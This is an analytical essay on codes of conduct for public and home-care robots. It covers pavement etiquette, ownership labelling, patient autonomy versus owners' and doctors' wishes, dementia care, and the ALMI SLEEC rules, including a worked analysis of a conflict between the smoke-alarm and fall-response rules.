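Requiring robots to yield seems much better than giving them the status of pedestrians. A robot loses only time by waiting, while a wheelchair user who has to leave the pavement may end up in traffic. However, a written rule does not guarantee that robots will follow it. Trujano (2026) reported in *Robot traverses sidewalks, streets in Pleasanton to assess accessibility, safety* that in September 2026 a robot checking pavement accessibility for the Californian city of Pleasanton crossed the main street against a red light.

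How much these robots hinder disabled pedestrians is still uncertain. The City of Boston says its experiments with delivery robots are partly meant to find out how the robots affect disabled people, older adults and children. Accessibility advocates' objections are a good reason to investigate, but they don't measure how often a robot blocks somebody or for how long.

Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) argue in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* that the international standard for personal care robots can't guarantee people's safety in public spaces. Van der Schoor and colleagues point out that the standard covers snow, slopes and steps but not crowds or unspoken social norms.

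A sweeper's code should therefore reverse Porvoo's advice when the pavement is too narrow for both the robot and a wheelchair user. The robot should back up to a wider place and wait there. If it stopped where it was, as the delivery robots in the Danish hospital basement did, the wheelchair user would be stuck.

### Whose robot is this?

A pedestrian who wants to complain about a robot first has to find out whom to complain to. *FIT Guidelines* (Høystad, 2026), a booklet from a master's thesis at TU Delft, offers designers eight guidelines for robots in public spaces, all meant to benefit bystanders. Four concern what the robot is for, and the other four concern who is responsible for it.

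Høystad compares robots with scaffolding, which carries a company name and a telephone number. A robot should likewise display a legible name, not only a logo, and the name should be visible from several sides. It should also show a telephone number or another way to contact somebody who actually controls it. A general customer service line or a chatbot is not enough. Somebody should be reachable whenever the robot is out, even at 11 at night. The robot should also show signs that people look after it, such as hatches and charging ports, and carry a licence plate or certification mark if it has one. Høystad warns against fake hatches and misleading marks.

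She tested the guidelines in a survey of 62 people, who rated AI-generated images of robots. Robots that followed the guidelines scored significantly higher for acceptance, and the cues made their purpose and ownership clearer. This is reasonable evidence that people understand the labels, but it doesn't show that calling the number on a real robot would get them help. People could also become more accepting of a robot even if its owner were no more accountable. The ownership cues are visual, so they do little for a blind person who has walked into the robot. A raised telephone number, or a button that reads it aloud, would help.

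Porvoo meets part of this standard. The city publishes a WhatsApp number for the remote monitoring centre, which has real control over the robot. But the city's telephone line is open only on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m., and the robot works mainly at night. Somebody without WhatsApp who meets it at midnight could call the emergency services, but only in real danger. Since the city and Trombia share control, the robot should carry both names and one number that somebody answers whenever it is sweeping.

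### One blocked robot under two codes

Suppose a man steps in front of a robot, refuses to move and orders it to leave. In the hospital, he is a visitor who is tired of the robot passing his mother's bed, and the robot is carrying antibiotics to the next ward. On the street, he is a resident who does not want cameras outside his front door. Both robots should stop and not push past him. After that, the two codes could reasonably differ, and the following is a proposal for how.

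| | Hospital delivery robot | Street sweeper |
|---|---|---|
| Who may give the order | Anyone can stop it, but only staff can send it away | Anyone can stop it and make it back off, but only the operator can end its round |
| What the robot says | "Delivery stopped. Staff are on their way", quietly or on a screen | "Stopped. The operator's number is on the side", aloud if the law allows, otherwise with a light and a printed sign |
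| What it records | Time, place, load, and the badge of any staff member who sends it away | Time and place, with images kept only after damage or injury |
| Whom it calls | A nurse nearby and the ward that is waiting | The remote monitoring centre, and emergency services if somebody is in danger |

The visitor can't send the hospital robot away because a patient is waiting for the antibiotics. A nurse can, since she can judge the urgency and carry them herself if necessary. The hospital knows who its staff are, so the robot can check a badge.

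The resident has no such authority, but the sweeper can still do more of what he wants, because nobody is harmed if one stretch of pavement stays dirty until the next day. But if any passer-by could send the robot home, a few people could stop the cleaning of a whole district, much as they could under Asimov's second law. So the robot moves out of the resident's way and puts him in touch with a person he can argue with. Both codes need somebody on duty to take the call, and EU machinery and AI law also requires human oversight.

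The operator will probably want to record more than the table allows. In *How safe are service robots in urban environments?*, Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues observed that young people were extremely curious about robots and quite often treated them aggressively. They use the word "bullying" for improper and violent behaviour meant to damage a robot or impede its work. Some people who block a sweeper will be bullies in this sense, but the resident is only objecting, and the two might look much the same in the robot's sensor data. If the operator kept pictures of everyone who stood in the way, people with a legitimate complaint might be afraid to make it. The drawback of the stricter rule is that someone who blocks the robot for fun, without damaging it, will stay anonymous.

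For the same reason, the sweeper shouldn't call the police just because somebody is in its way. The draft Russian rules would require the company that owns a delivery robot to call the traffic police and send a representative to the scene after an accident that causes injuries or damage. A sweeper's code could include both duties, because a telephone number isn't enough help for an injured pedestrian.

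If the man in the hospital still refuses to move, a nurse can carry the antibiotics to the next ward. On the street, the operator can send the sweeper round the corner and try again another night. If he is there again on the third night, the city should talk to him and his neighbours about whether they want the robot on their street.

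## Home care robots and the choice between owner and patient

A home care robot may belong to someone other than the patient, such as a hospital that sends it home to monitor the patient's health or a worried relative who buys it. The owner and the patient may then want different things. A patient who can't cook or fetch things lives with the robot's rules all day, whereas someone who dislikes a robot street sweeper has to put up with it for only a few minutes.

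### A drink for Emma and junk food for Jack

In February 2015, the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that studies how to design and regulate robots, asked readers of the website Robohub about two fictional patients. Emma is 68, an alcoholic, and too frail to cook or fetch things. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells her care robot to bring her alcohol. Jack is 42 and severely obese, and a stroke has left him unable to move the right side of his body. His doctor has recommended a healthy diet to lower the risk of another stroke, but he orders junk food.

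Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports 325 responses. In both cases, more than three-quarters of respondents said that a robot the patient owned should obey at least some of the time. When somebody else owned the robot, fewer than half said so. People who answered "never" for the patient's own robot also answered "never" when somebody else owned it, and almost half of those who had answered "always" switched to "never".

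The poll also asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on who owns it, and respondents split evenly. This is consistent with the large shift in the other answers if the people who changed their answers were the same people who said ownership should matter, but the published results do not show whether they were. Some respondents may also have treated the owner as a clue to the robot's purpose, since a robot from the hospital sounds like part of the treatment.

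Anyone who read Robohub's invitation, *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015), could answer the poll, so the respondents were people who follow robotics news and chose to take part. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to public opinion, and a worse one to what patients think. The invitation also quoted an argument from an earlier poll on self-driving cars, which may have primed people to think about ownership: "I bought the car. It should protect me." Still, many respondents changed their answer when only the owner changed.

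It also collected hundreds of comments, which the initiative sorted into three groups. Some respondents thought people may do as they like with their own property, others put the patient's health first, and the rest looked for a compromise. One suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey, and another wanted the patient and doctor to program it together.

### Does owning the robot settle the matter?

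Respondents who appealed to property were relying on a short argument:

1. A care robot is property.
2. Owners may direct what their property does.
3. So the owner's wishes decide whether Emma gets her drink.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and the UK principles of 2010 also treat robots as products. The second is true only within limits, because owning a thing doesn't by itself give the owner control over the person using it. A landlord can't tell a tenant what to eat in the flat, and a hospital can't keep a patient in a bed just because it owns the bed.

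With a care robot, this difference is easy to miss because the robot does what Emma's arms and legs used to do. If it won't bring a bottle from the kitchen, she can't get up and fetch it, so a decision about what the robot may do is, in practice, also a decision about what she can do.

A hospital that owns the robot has a fair claim to limit what the robot is used for. It could lend Emma a robot that monitors her health and carries her meals but does not deliver alcohol, much as a visiting nurse might decline to go to the off-licence. Emma would be no worse off than without the robot, as long as she knew about the limit before accepting the robot. The hospital's claim is weaker if the robot has replaced a human carer who used to do all her shopping. The hospital could not justify having the robot pour away a bottle that a neighbour had brought, because that goes beyond declining to help her.

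An insurer could limit the robot's tasks in the same way, but the insurer's interests overlap only partly with Emma's. It saves money if she stays healthy, but it might also save money by using a record of her drinking to contest a claim. Letting the insurer decide what the robot reports would be a bad idea, even if the insurer paid for the robot.

A daughter who buys a care robot for her mother probably knows her well, and may be the one who finds her if she falls. But buying the robot gives the daughter no new authority over her mother's drinking. If her mother had legally appointed her to make decisions about her care, she would have that authority whoever had bought the robot. The argument for deferring to the owner looks even weaker when the robot is leased, since the legal owner could be a finance company, which nobody would consult about a patient's diet.

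Even when Emma owns the robot, the argument from ownership reaches a plausible answer for a poor reason. She has a say over her drinking because it is her body and her home. If that say came from buying the robot, patients who couldn't afford one would have less control over their lives than patients who could. The argument would also entitle her to have the robot bring the car keys after she has been drinking, which is wrong because she might kill somebody on the road.

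An owner may reasonably decide which services a robot offers, but ownership does little to settle whether the robot may overrule the patient.

### The patient's health against the patient's wishes

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, a position paper by Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), also uses the example of a robot that refuses beer to an alcoholic homeowner. They argue that a robot should give reasons whenever it refuses an order, and that users should be able to override a refusal made for their own safety, but not one that protects other people, who can't accept the risk in the same way. To override a refusal, the user would have to show that they are authorised to do so and accept liability for what follows.

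For Emma, this comes close to the poll respondent's idea of a robot that objects and then obeys. The robot reminds her of the doctor's advice, she insists, and it brings the drink. But Slavkovik and colleagues do not specify who grants the authorisation. If the hospital controls the list, it can leave Emma off and, as the owner, keep the decision for itself. The minimum rules for every service the robot offers should therefore let a patient override a refusal made for her own safety. The scheme has not been tested on a robot or with patients, so it is unclear how a tired or drunk person would cope with a request to accept liability.

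Some people will object that an alcoholic's order for a drink is hardly a free choice. Jenkins and Draper (2015) argue that it can be right to limit older people's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. Jack is not old, but the argument fits him well, since a second stroke could take away abilities he needs to run his own life. But almost any health rule would pass this test, because illness eventually restricts nearly everyone's choices.

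A better way to protect Emma's long-term autonomy is to ask her, when she is sober, how the robot should handle her drinking. She might tell it to refuse after the second glass, or to wait an hour before bringing another, and say how long the instruction should last. The robot would then enforce her decision rather than the hospital's. If she has given no instruction, it should warn her and bring the drink. If the amount could kill her that evening, the robot should treat the situation as an emergency and call somebody.

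### Choosing the rules by survey

Another approach is to survey many people about what a care robot may do and program it with the rules they agree on. In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), Dieter Vanderelst of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Jurgen Willems of the University of Hamburg proposed asking patients, their families, caregivers and health professionals. They argued that rules derived from moral philosophy tend to be too vague to program, and that a machine-learning system can pick up biases from its training data and is hard to inspect. A survey yields concrete rules that anyone can read and dispute.

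Vanderelst and Willems invented a patient named Annie, an elderly woman who lives at home with a robot and refuses to take her medicine. For the full study, they recruited respondents through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. They analysed 223 of the 304 people who completed the survey, leaving out those who failed a control question and those whose internet address was a duplicate or did not appear to be in the United States.

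The survey listed 12 things the robot could do, six that might violate Annie's privacy and six that might violate her autonomy. The mildest included doing nothing and repeating the request, and the harshest was physically restraining her. The robot could also tell her doctor or a person she trusts. Respondents first ranked each set of six by how serious the violation was. They then read about eight non-fatal conditions that Annie would develop without the medicine, such as severe neck pain or acute schizophrenia, and chose the actions they would permit in each case. The conditions had disability weights from 0.003 to 0.778, on a scale where 0 means full health and 1 is equivalent to death.

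Vanderelst and Willems measured agreement on the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (everybody gives the same order). Suppose *m* people rank *n* actions. Add up the ranks that each action receives, and let *S* be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

If three people put three actions in the same order, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, so *S* is 18 and *W* is 1. If one of the three swaps the first two actions, the totals become 4, 5 and 9, and *W* falls to about 0.78. If all the totals are equal, *W* is 0.

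The survey found a *W* of 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy. With this many respondents, *W* is almost equal to the average rank correlation between pairs of respondents, so people agreed moderately about what restricts a patient's freedom and only loosely about what invades her privacy. *W* measures agreement about how the actions rank, not about whether the robot may perform them. Two people can both think that restraining Annie is worse than telling her doctor and still disagree about whether the robot may tell her doctor.

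On what to permit, agreement exceeded 75% for about half of the 96 combinations of action and condition. Differences in how people ranked the actions did not explain the disagreement over the rest. Vanderelst and Willems drew five rules from the results:

- The robot should always repeat the request to take the medicine.
- It should never restrain a patient.
- It should always do something if the patient would otherwise develop acute schizophrenia.
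- If the condition is severe, it should record the refusal and inform the doctor, a trusted person or both.
- If the condition is less severe, it should never constrain the patient's autonomy.

Vanderelst and Willems set out to find rules that almost everybody accepted. Agreement of just over 75% is well short of that, since 55 of the 223 respondents could still object. For the most severe conditions, where Annie has most to lose, respondents did not agree on which restrictions of her autonomy were acceptable. The researchers expect more agreement about a real robot in a particular place, because their respondents had to imagine many of the details. That is plausible, but this survey could not test it.

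### Can a majority decide for Annie?

Vanderelst and Willems count legitimacy among the advantages of their method, but their respondents were not the group they had proposed in 2016. The median age was 34, the oldest respondent was 67, and only a few worked in health care. Most were probably much younger than Annie. The sample gives some idea of what American internet users find acceptable, but a Dutch or Japanese care provider would have little reason to rely on it.

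A better sample would solve only part of the problem. Even if three-quarters of older patients wanted a robot to tell a trusted relative when they refused their medicine, Annie might have a good reason not to want her son told, or to refuse a drug that makes her sick. Adults who can make their own decisions generally have the right to refuse treatment, no matter how many other people would prefer them to accept it.

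The five rules also differ in how much they need Annie's consent. The bans on restraining her and on constraining her over a minor condition protect her from other people, and majority support seems enough reason to build them in. Telling her doctor is something the robot does to her, so she should decide beforehand whom it may tell and about what. Repeating the request is mild, but the rule sets no limit, so the robot could ask every five minutes, which would be hard to live with.

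Robohub's announcement of the survey had itself suggested that robots might need a lot of tuning by the user if answers varied widely. For about half of the combinations, that seems the right conclusion. Surveys are useful for finding things that hardly anybody would accept and for choosing sensible defaults, which the patient can then change. (Writing such rules precisely enough for a robot, and checking that they don't conflict, is a further job.)

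### When the patient has dementia

A patient can set the robot's rules only while she is able to understand them. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a systematic review, lists open questions that include who should decide when people are cognitively impaired and whether robots may act without consent to protect them. A common answer to the first question is the family. One caregiver in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) assumed that a relative could consent for a patient with dementia. A relative may often be the best choice available, but could also be the person who bought the robot and receives its reports.

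People's views on who should be in charge depend on their position. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, showed picture stories about a household "bot" to 16 healthy older adults and to nine pairs, each a person with memory problems and a family caregiver. The healthy group wanted a bot that did only what they told it. People with memory problems wanted it to speak up for them when they no longer could. Caregivers wanted the final say because they felt responsible for what happened. A 70-year-old woman with memory problems suggested including the bot in her legal papers while her mind was still clear, as with a will.

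Her suggestion extends the idea of asking Emma when she is sober, and it seems the best starting point for a robot's code in dementia care. It gives the people around her something to check the robot's conduct against. But earlier instructions can clash with what a person wants now. Someone who asked at 70 to be kept to a strict diet may be miserable without cake at 80. Where the harm is small and the present wish is clear, the robot should follow the present wish.

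When a person with dementia gives a robot an order, it is often better for the robot to redirect them than to obey or refuse. For *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) interviewed 14 caregivers and practitioners about people who lose track of the time or of where they are. Twelve were open to help from a robot if it supported people without correcting them. Caregivers explained that correction can upset a person, so they sometimes leave a mistake alone. Ten wanted the robot to involve a caregiver in some situations, such as when someone might be in danger. If a woman gets dressed for work at three in the morning, the robot could mention that it is still dark and suggest going back to bed. It would wake her husband only if she headed for the front door. None of the interviewees had dementia, so they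 may have underestimated how annoying such a robot would be.

Relatives can also gain power over a patient by watching, without giving the robot any orders. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes an earlier study of a robot that used a camera to detect falls in the bathroom. When the older person asked it to stop filming, medical staff thought it should respect the request, while caregivers thought observation was part of their duty. The researchers responded by designing software that analyses the movement of a person's joints without storing the camera footage. This removes the most embarrassing pictures, but the robot still monitors a person who asked it to stop.

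Consent at the start is a poor guide to what people will want to share later. In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2026) followed a healthy 81-year-old woman and her son for three months. An AI wrote a daily summary from data collected by her smartwatch and sensors in her flat, and she had about an hour to delete sentences before it went to her son. She had been comfortable sharing everything beforehand, but once the summaries began, she worried about how he would take the heart-rate readings and felt that accurate sentences about her moving around the kitchen made her look housebound. She deleted ten sentences in total, on three different days.

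This was one family on good terms, with sensors instead of a robot, and the mother had no memory problems. If she did nothing within the hour, the system sent the summary anyway. That default would be wrong for somebody with dementia, who may be silent only because she has forgotten the summary exists. A robot could tell the family each morning that she is up and safe, and send more only if she agrees or there is danger. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) treats the right to refuse, pause or mute a device as part of privacy, and points out that changes in a person's mental state, the staff and the visitors complicate consent. A good candidate for a minimum rule is that the robot must have a pause button that works for the patient, whoever owns the robot.

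The hardest cases are those in which someone could die if the robot pauses. In one story that Chang and colleagues used, Felix has memory problems and has wandered off before. While his wife is out shopping, he walks towards the front door, and the robot locks it and sends her a message. A better code would have the robot talk to him first and call his wife or a neighbour at once. It should lock the door only if a person can reach him quickly, and only if Felix agreed to this while he was still able to or somebody with legal authority over his care has approved it. The door must also open if there is a fire.

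## An assistive robot's code written with stakeholders and checked for contradictions

Someone who has fallen at home may not want the robot to call an ambulance, and a code could respect that with a rule against calling when the user refuses help. But that rule could stop the robot from calling if a fire then broke out, or if the user were unconscious and couldn't agree to a call.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, propose a process for finding such faults before a robot enters anybody's home. It has five stages:

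1. List what the robot can sense and do.
2. Work out its rules with stakeholders, such as users, carers, lawyers and engineers.
3. Check the rules for contradictions and similar faults.
4. Build the rules into the robot.
5. Verify that the robot's design follows them.

If a stage fails, the developers return to an earlier one, and if that doesn't help, they cancel the robot. Calinescu and colleagues call the rules *SLEEC rules* because they cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Their example comes from the ALMI project (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction), which built a prototype to help a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The prototype uses PAL Robotics' TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm.

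### What ALMI can sense and do

The ALMI researchers worked with potential users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona, a large Spanish care provider, to define two tasks. In one, the robot helps the user cook a simple pasta dish by bringing the ingredients and reminding them of each step. In the other, it calls emergency support if it finds the user lying on the floor or there is a fire.

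The developers describe the robot's capabilities as *events* and *measures*. An event happens at one moment, such as a smoke alarm going off or the robot making a call. A measure is a value the robot can look up whenever it needs to, such as whether the user is busy. Event names start with a capital letter (`MealTime`) and measure names with a lowercase one (`userOccupied`).

Some capabilities create problems that the code has to address. A camera that can recognise a fall, for example, can also film the user and any visitors. Others are needed to meet a norm, since a robot that can tell when somebody is unwell should also be able to fetch help. The ALMI researchers extended their list for this second reason, adding a way to check whether the user is busy before announcing a meal and a way to find out whether a fallen user agrees to a call.

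### How autonomy becomes assent

No sensor can measure a principle such as autonomy. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) presents a method, developed for a robot that helps people get dressed at home, for turning such principles into rules.

Stakeholders begin with principles drawn from ethics, law and custom, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm. For each principle they look for a *proxy*, a concrete stand-in. Townsend and colleagues use two proxies for autonomy, the user's assent and the user's instructions. The stakeholders match each proxy with one of the robot's capabilities. Voice recognition suits assent, because the robot can ask a question and listen to the answer. If no capability fits, the robot can't carry out the rule, and the developers have to add one or do without.

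Once they have a proxy and a capability, the stakeholders write a simple rule, look for ways it could cause harm, and add exceptions. Townsend and colleagues show this with a rule about curtains. To respect autonomy, the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. To protect privacy, they add an exception that if the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why. This refusal might upset the user badly, so they add another exception that the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed.

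The result is much more usable than a general instruction to respect autonomy and privacy, and anybody can read it and object. One objection is that the last exception teaches the user that they can get their way by getting upset. Another is that it could embarrass the user later, when they realise the neighbours could see in. Townsend and colleagues leave such trade-offs to the stakeholders.

A proxy also captures only part of the principle it stands for, as Townsend and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who has fallen may say no because they are confused or ashamed, and the robot will record the same answer as it would from someone who had thought it through. Silence is even harder to interpret, because a silent person has neither assented nor refused.

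### Three rules for ALMI

Calinescu and colleagues give three sample rules for ALMI. This table separates their parts:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | `MealTime` | `InformUser` within 10 minutes | `userOccupied`, then `RemindLater` |
| R2 | `SmokeDetectorAlarm` | `CallEmergencySupport` within 2 minutes | No exception |
| R3 | `HumanOnFloor` | `CallEmergencySupport` within 4 minutes | `not humanAssents`, then `not CallEmergencySupport` within 4 minutes |

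Written as a single line, R2 is `when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes`. The event after "when" is the *trigger*, which activates the rule. The response comes after "then", and "within" sets a time limit that starts at the trigger. An "unless" clause, which the researchers call a *defeater*, gives a condition under which the robot does something else. If the clause names no alternative, the rule stops applying.

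Putting "not" in front of a response bans that response for the length of its time limit. The exception in R3 therefore forbids the robot from calling emergency support within four minutes of finding somebody on the floor who does not assent.

"Unless" is harder to translate into logic than it looks. Some formal versions of SLEEC rules treat it as a plain "or", and *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) criticises this for producing inconsistencies. Take the curtain rule, and let *p* mean that the curtains open, *q* that the user is undressed and *r* that the user is highly distressed. One could write the rule as

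*p* ∨ *q* ∨ *r*

or as

(*p* ∨ *q*) ∧ (*p* ∨ *r*),

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Suppose the user is undressed but calm and the curtains stay closed, so that only *q* is true. The robot then satisfies the first formula and violates the second, although both look like fair translations of the same sentence. The first is also too weak, because it would still be true if the robot opened the curtains on a calm, undressed user.

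### A smoke alarm after a refusal

Suppose the user falls at minute 0, is fully awake, and tells the robot not to call anybody. Soon after, the pasta pot boils dry and sets off the smoke alarm. R3 forbids a call until its ban ends, while R2 requires one within two minutes of the alarm. Whether the robot can obey both depends on when the alarm sounds and how long the ban lasts.

Calinescu and colleagues give the length of the ban as four minutes in the rule they print but three in their explanation of the clash. This table shows how both versions work out, along with the one-minute ban they propose as a repair.

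| Alarm sounds at | R2 deadline | Four-minute ban | Three-minute ban | One-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:30 | 2:30 | No lawful moment to call | No lawful moment to call | Can call from 1:00 |
| 1:30 | 3:30 | No lawful moment to call | Can call from 3:00 | Can call at once |
| 2:30 | 4:30 | Can call from 4:00 | Can call from 3:00 | Can call at once |
| 3:30 | 5:30 | Can call from 4:00 | Can call at once | Can call at once |

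In general, if the ban lasts *b* minutes, R2 allows *d* minutes, and the alarm sounds *s* minutes after the fall, the robot can obey both rules only if

*s* + *d* > *b*.

With a four-minute ban, the rules contradict each other if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall. With a three-minute ban, they do so only if it sounds in the first minute. Calinescu and colleagues are right that the rules clash, but they describe a clash whenever the alarm sounds within three minutes, which is too broad for either version. An alarm two and a half minutes after the fall would delay the call, but the robot could still make it in time.

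The one-minute ban removes the contradiction when the fall comes first, since R2 always leaves the robot at least a minute to call after the ban ends. The contradiction can still arise when the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at 0:00, giving the robot until 2:00 to call, and the user falls at 1:30 and refuses help before the robot has called. The ban then runs until 2:30, so the robot misses its deadline. A robot that called as soon as it heard the alarm would avoid this, but R2 does not require it to do so.

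The repair also weakens the user's refusal, because after one minute the robot may call even if there is no fire and the user still says no. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, warn that a repaired rule may no longer do what the stakeholders wanted. Giving the robot more time after a smoke alarm would be worse. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, describe an ALMI smoke rule with a limit of 300 seconds. A four-minute ban that began before the alarm would end within that limit, so the rules would be consistent in that case, but somebody could lie in a smoke-filled kitchen for five minutes before the robot called.

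It seems better to keep the four-minute ban but end it early if a smoke alarm sounds. A fall mainly endangers the user, who may decide to take the risk, but a fire also endangers the neighbours. Slavkovik and colleagues drew the same distinction when they argued that users may override a robot's refusal if it is meant to protect them, but not if it protects others.

### The user who can't answer

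R3 has a different fault when the user is unconscious. The user can't assent, so the measure `humanAssents` is false. The "unless" clause then applies, and the robot must not call for four minutes. After that it may call, but R3 no longer requires it to, so a rule meant to respect people's wishes could leave an unconscious user on the floor without help.

Calinescu and colleagues repair both faults in a revised rule, R3'. It keeps the trigger and the four-minute limit for calling, and changes only the exception:

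| | R3 | R3' |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for the ban | `not humanAssents` | `not humanAssents` and `userResponsive` |
| Length of the ban | 4 minutes | 1 minute |

The ban now applies only if the user responds but does not assent. If the user is unresponsive, the basic rule holds and the robot must call within four minutes. The robot therefore needs a new capability to check whether the user responds. It could ask "Are you okay?" and use its perception software to look for a reaction. The developers thus have to return to stage 1 to fix a fault they found in stage 3.

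R3' is clearly better than R3, but it still has gaps. A user might refuse help and then pass out two minutes later. If the robot checks for a response only at the beginning, R3' does not require it to call for help. Calinescu and colleagues list how often a robot should refresh such measures as an open challenge. In this case, the robot could ask again every minute for as long as the person stays on the floor, and treat silence as a new emergency.

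### How software finds the faults

A careful reader can find these problems by hand when there are three rules, but this gets much harder with more rules, and two kinds of software can help. One translates the rules into a mathematical language for timed processes and looks for pairs that no robot could always obey together, such as R2 and R3. It also finds redundant rules, where obeying one always means obeying another. The other translates the whole set into logic and searches for sequences of events that cause problems.

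The tool in the second group, LEGOS-SLEEC, can also detect rules that are too strict or too weak, but the developers first have to specify what it should check. To find rules that are too strict, they list things the robot must remain able to do, such as calling for an unresponsive person. To find rules that are too weak, they list outcomes to prevent. For example, R1 lets the robot postpone a meal reminder while the user is busy but sets no limit on the delay, so somebody with memory problems who watches television all afternoon might never hear about lunch. The software can flag this problem only if the developers have listed "the user never hears about the meal" as an outcome to prevent.

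Faults are common in rules written by several people. Feng and colleagues tested their method on 233 rules from nine projects, including care robots and a drone that looks for tree disease, and counted 62 faults. Kolyakov and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Feng's, give 40 for a set of the same size. Lawyers, ethicists and engineers have different priorities, which can make their rules conflict, but Feng and colleagues note that even one person's rules can conflict. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives an example from another care system, where a rule that protected the user's autonomy and privacy blocked a notification to the caregiver.

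The checking software's raw output is hard to read because it lists events and clock ticks. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) therefore had a language model explain each fault in English and suggest two repairs. They tested this on two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology, who had 25 minutes to repair rules containing deliberate faults. On the ALMI rules, the group working by hand fixed two of four faults, while the group with the language model's help fixed all four in twelve and a half minutes. The group with help also did better on the rules for a forest-monitoring drone, although it needed the full 25 minutes.

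Two groups are too few to show how large the benefit is, but people without technical training seem to need this kind of help to take part. The risk is that a busy group may accept whichever repair the model suggests first, even though shortening the ban and lengthening the smoke rule's limit would both remove the same contradiction. Every suggestion should include an account of who would be worse off under it.

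### From rules to a working robot

In stage 4, the developers connect each term in the rules to something in the robot. `HumanOnFloor`, for example, becomes the output of a fall detector. They add examples of the rules being obeyed and broken to the training data. They also add *guardrails*, software that monitors the robot while it works and blocks actions the rules forbid. The developers can update the guardrails without retraining the whole robot.

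A rule can change when it is turned into a guardrail. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail for R3' that blocks a call unless the user assents or a more important trigger, such as a smoke alarm, applies. The smoke exception is sensible, but it is not in R3'. The description also omits whether the user is responsive, so a programmer who followed it literally would bring back the problem of the unconscious user, who cannot assent.

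Stage 5 should catch such mistakes. The developers model the robot's behaviour in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots, and software compares the model with the rules. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, an engineer has let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot carries on for three minutes, drops the task, and takes two more minutes to get the user's assent and make the call. The total of five minutes is one more than R3 allows, so the software reports a violation and lists the events that led to it.

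This is strong evidence about the design because the check covers sequences that testers might never try. It is much weaker evidence about what the robot detects in a real kitchen. R3 begins with the event `HumanOnFloor`, so if the camera misses somebody who has fallen behind the sofa, the rule is never triggered, and the robot can leave them there without breaking it.

### Rules that apply only in one setting

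ALMI has one set of rules for one home. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, add a label called SCOPE, which ties a rule to a setting. They mention a hospital and a restaurant as possible scopes, and a rule without a label applies everywhere. They also write "if" where the ALMI rules have "when". In their format, one robot could have different rules for a fall in a hospital and a fall at home. The following pair is invented to show how this might look:

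```
SCOPE Hospital
RULE F1
IF a person is on the floor THEN alert the nurse

SCOPE Home
RULE F2
IF a person is on the floor THEN call emergency support
UNLESS the person responds AND refuses help
IN WHICH CASE ask again AFTER 1 minute
```

A patient in hospital can't stop the robot from alerting a nurse, who is close by and can talk to them. At home, the user's refusal counts for more, because a call could bring strangers into the house.

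The label doesn't let rules express anything new, since the software joins the scope to the rule's condition with "and", but it lets people review the rules for one place without reading all the others. It would suit the arrangement proposed earlier for hospital wards, with labelled rules for each ward and unlabelled ones for the whole building. However, the format has no way to mark a rule that the owner may not remove. De Sanctis and colleagues designed their system to let new rules replace old ones while the robot is running. This is useful for updates, but minimum rules would need to be locked against removal or replacement.

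For their own tests, they wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre. The scopes were times, such as training or mealtime (12:30 to 1 p.m.), so the tests did not compare a hospital with a restaurant. Reading a clock would be easier for a robot than detecting that it had moved from a public corridor into somebody's private space.

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions, and the system responded as the rules required in all of them. The average delay was 76 milliseconds and the longest was 104, so a patient would hardly notice. They then ran another 5,500 cases on artificial rule sets of up to 60 rules with up to 20 clauses each. The time to work through the rules grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses (the fitted exponent was 2.07), so doubling the clauses makes this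 step take about four times as long. The step averaged about 15 milliseconds for a set about as large as the biggest real one they considered, which had 39 rules, so speed is not a serious obstacle to codes of a realistic size.

The tests gave the system its conditions directly, without relying on a robot's cameras or microphones. They show that it picks the right response if it is told, for example, that the patient is distressed. De Sanctis and colleagues also tried one rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot, but that prototype does not yet enforce time limits. It could not run any of the three ALMI rules as written, because they all depend on time limits.

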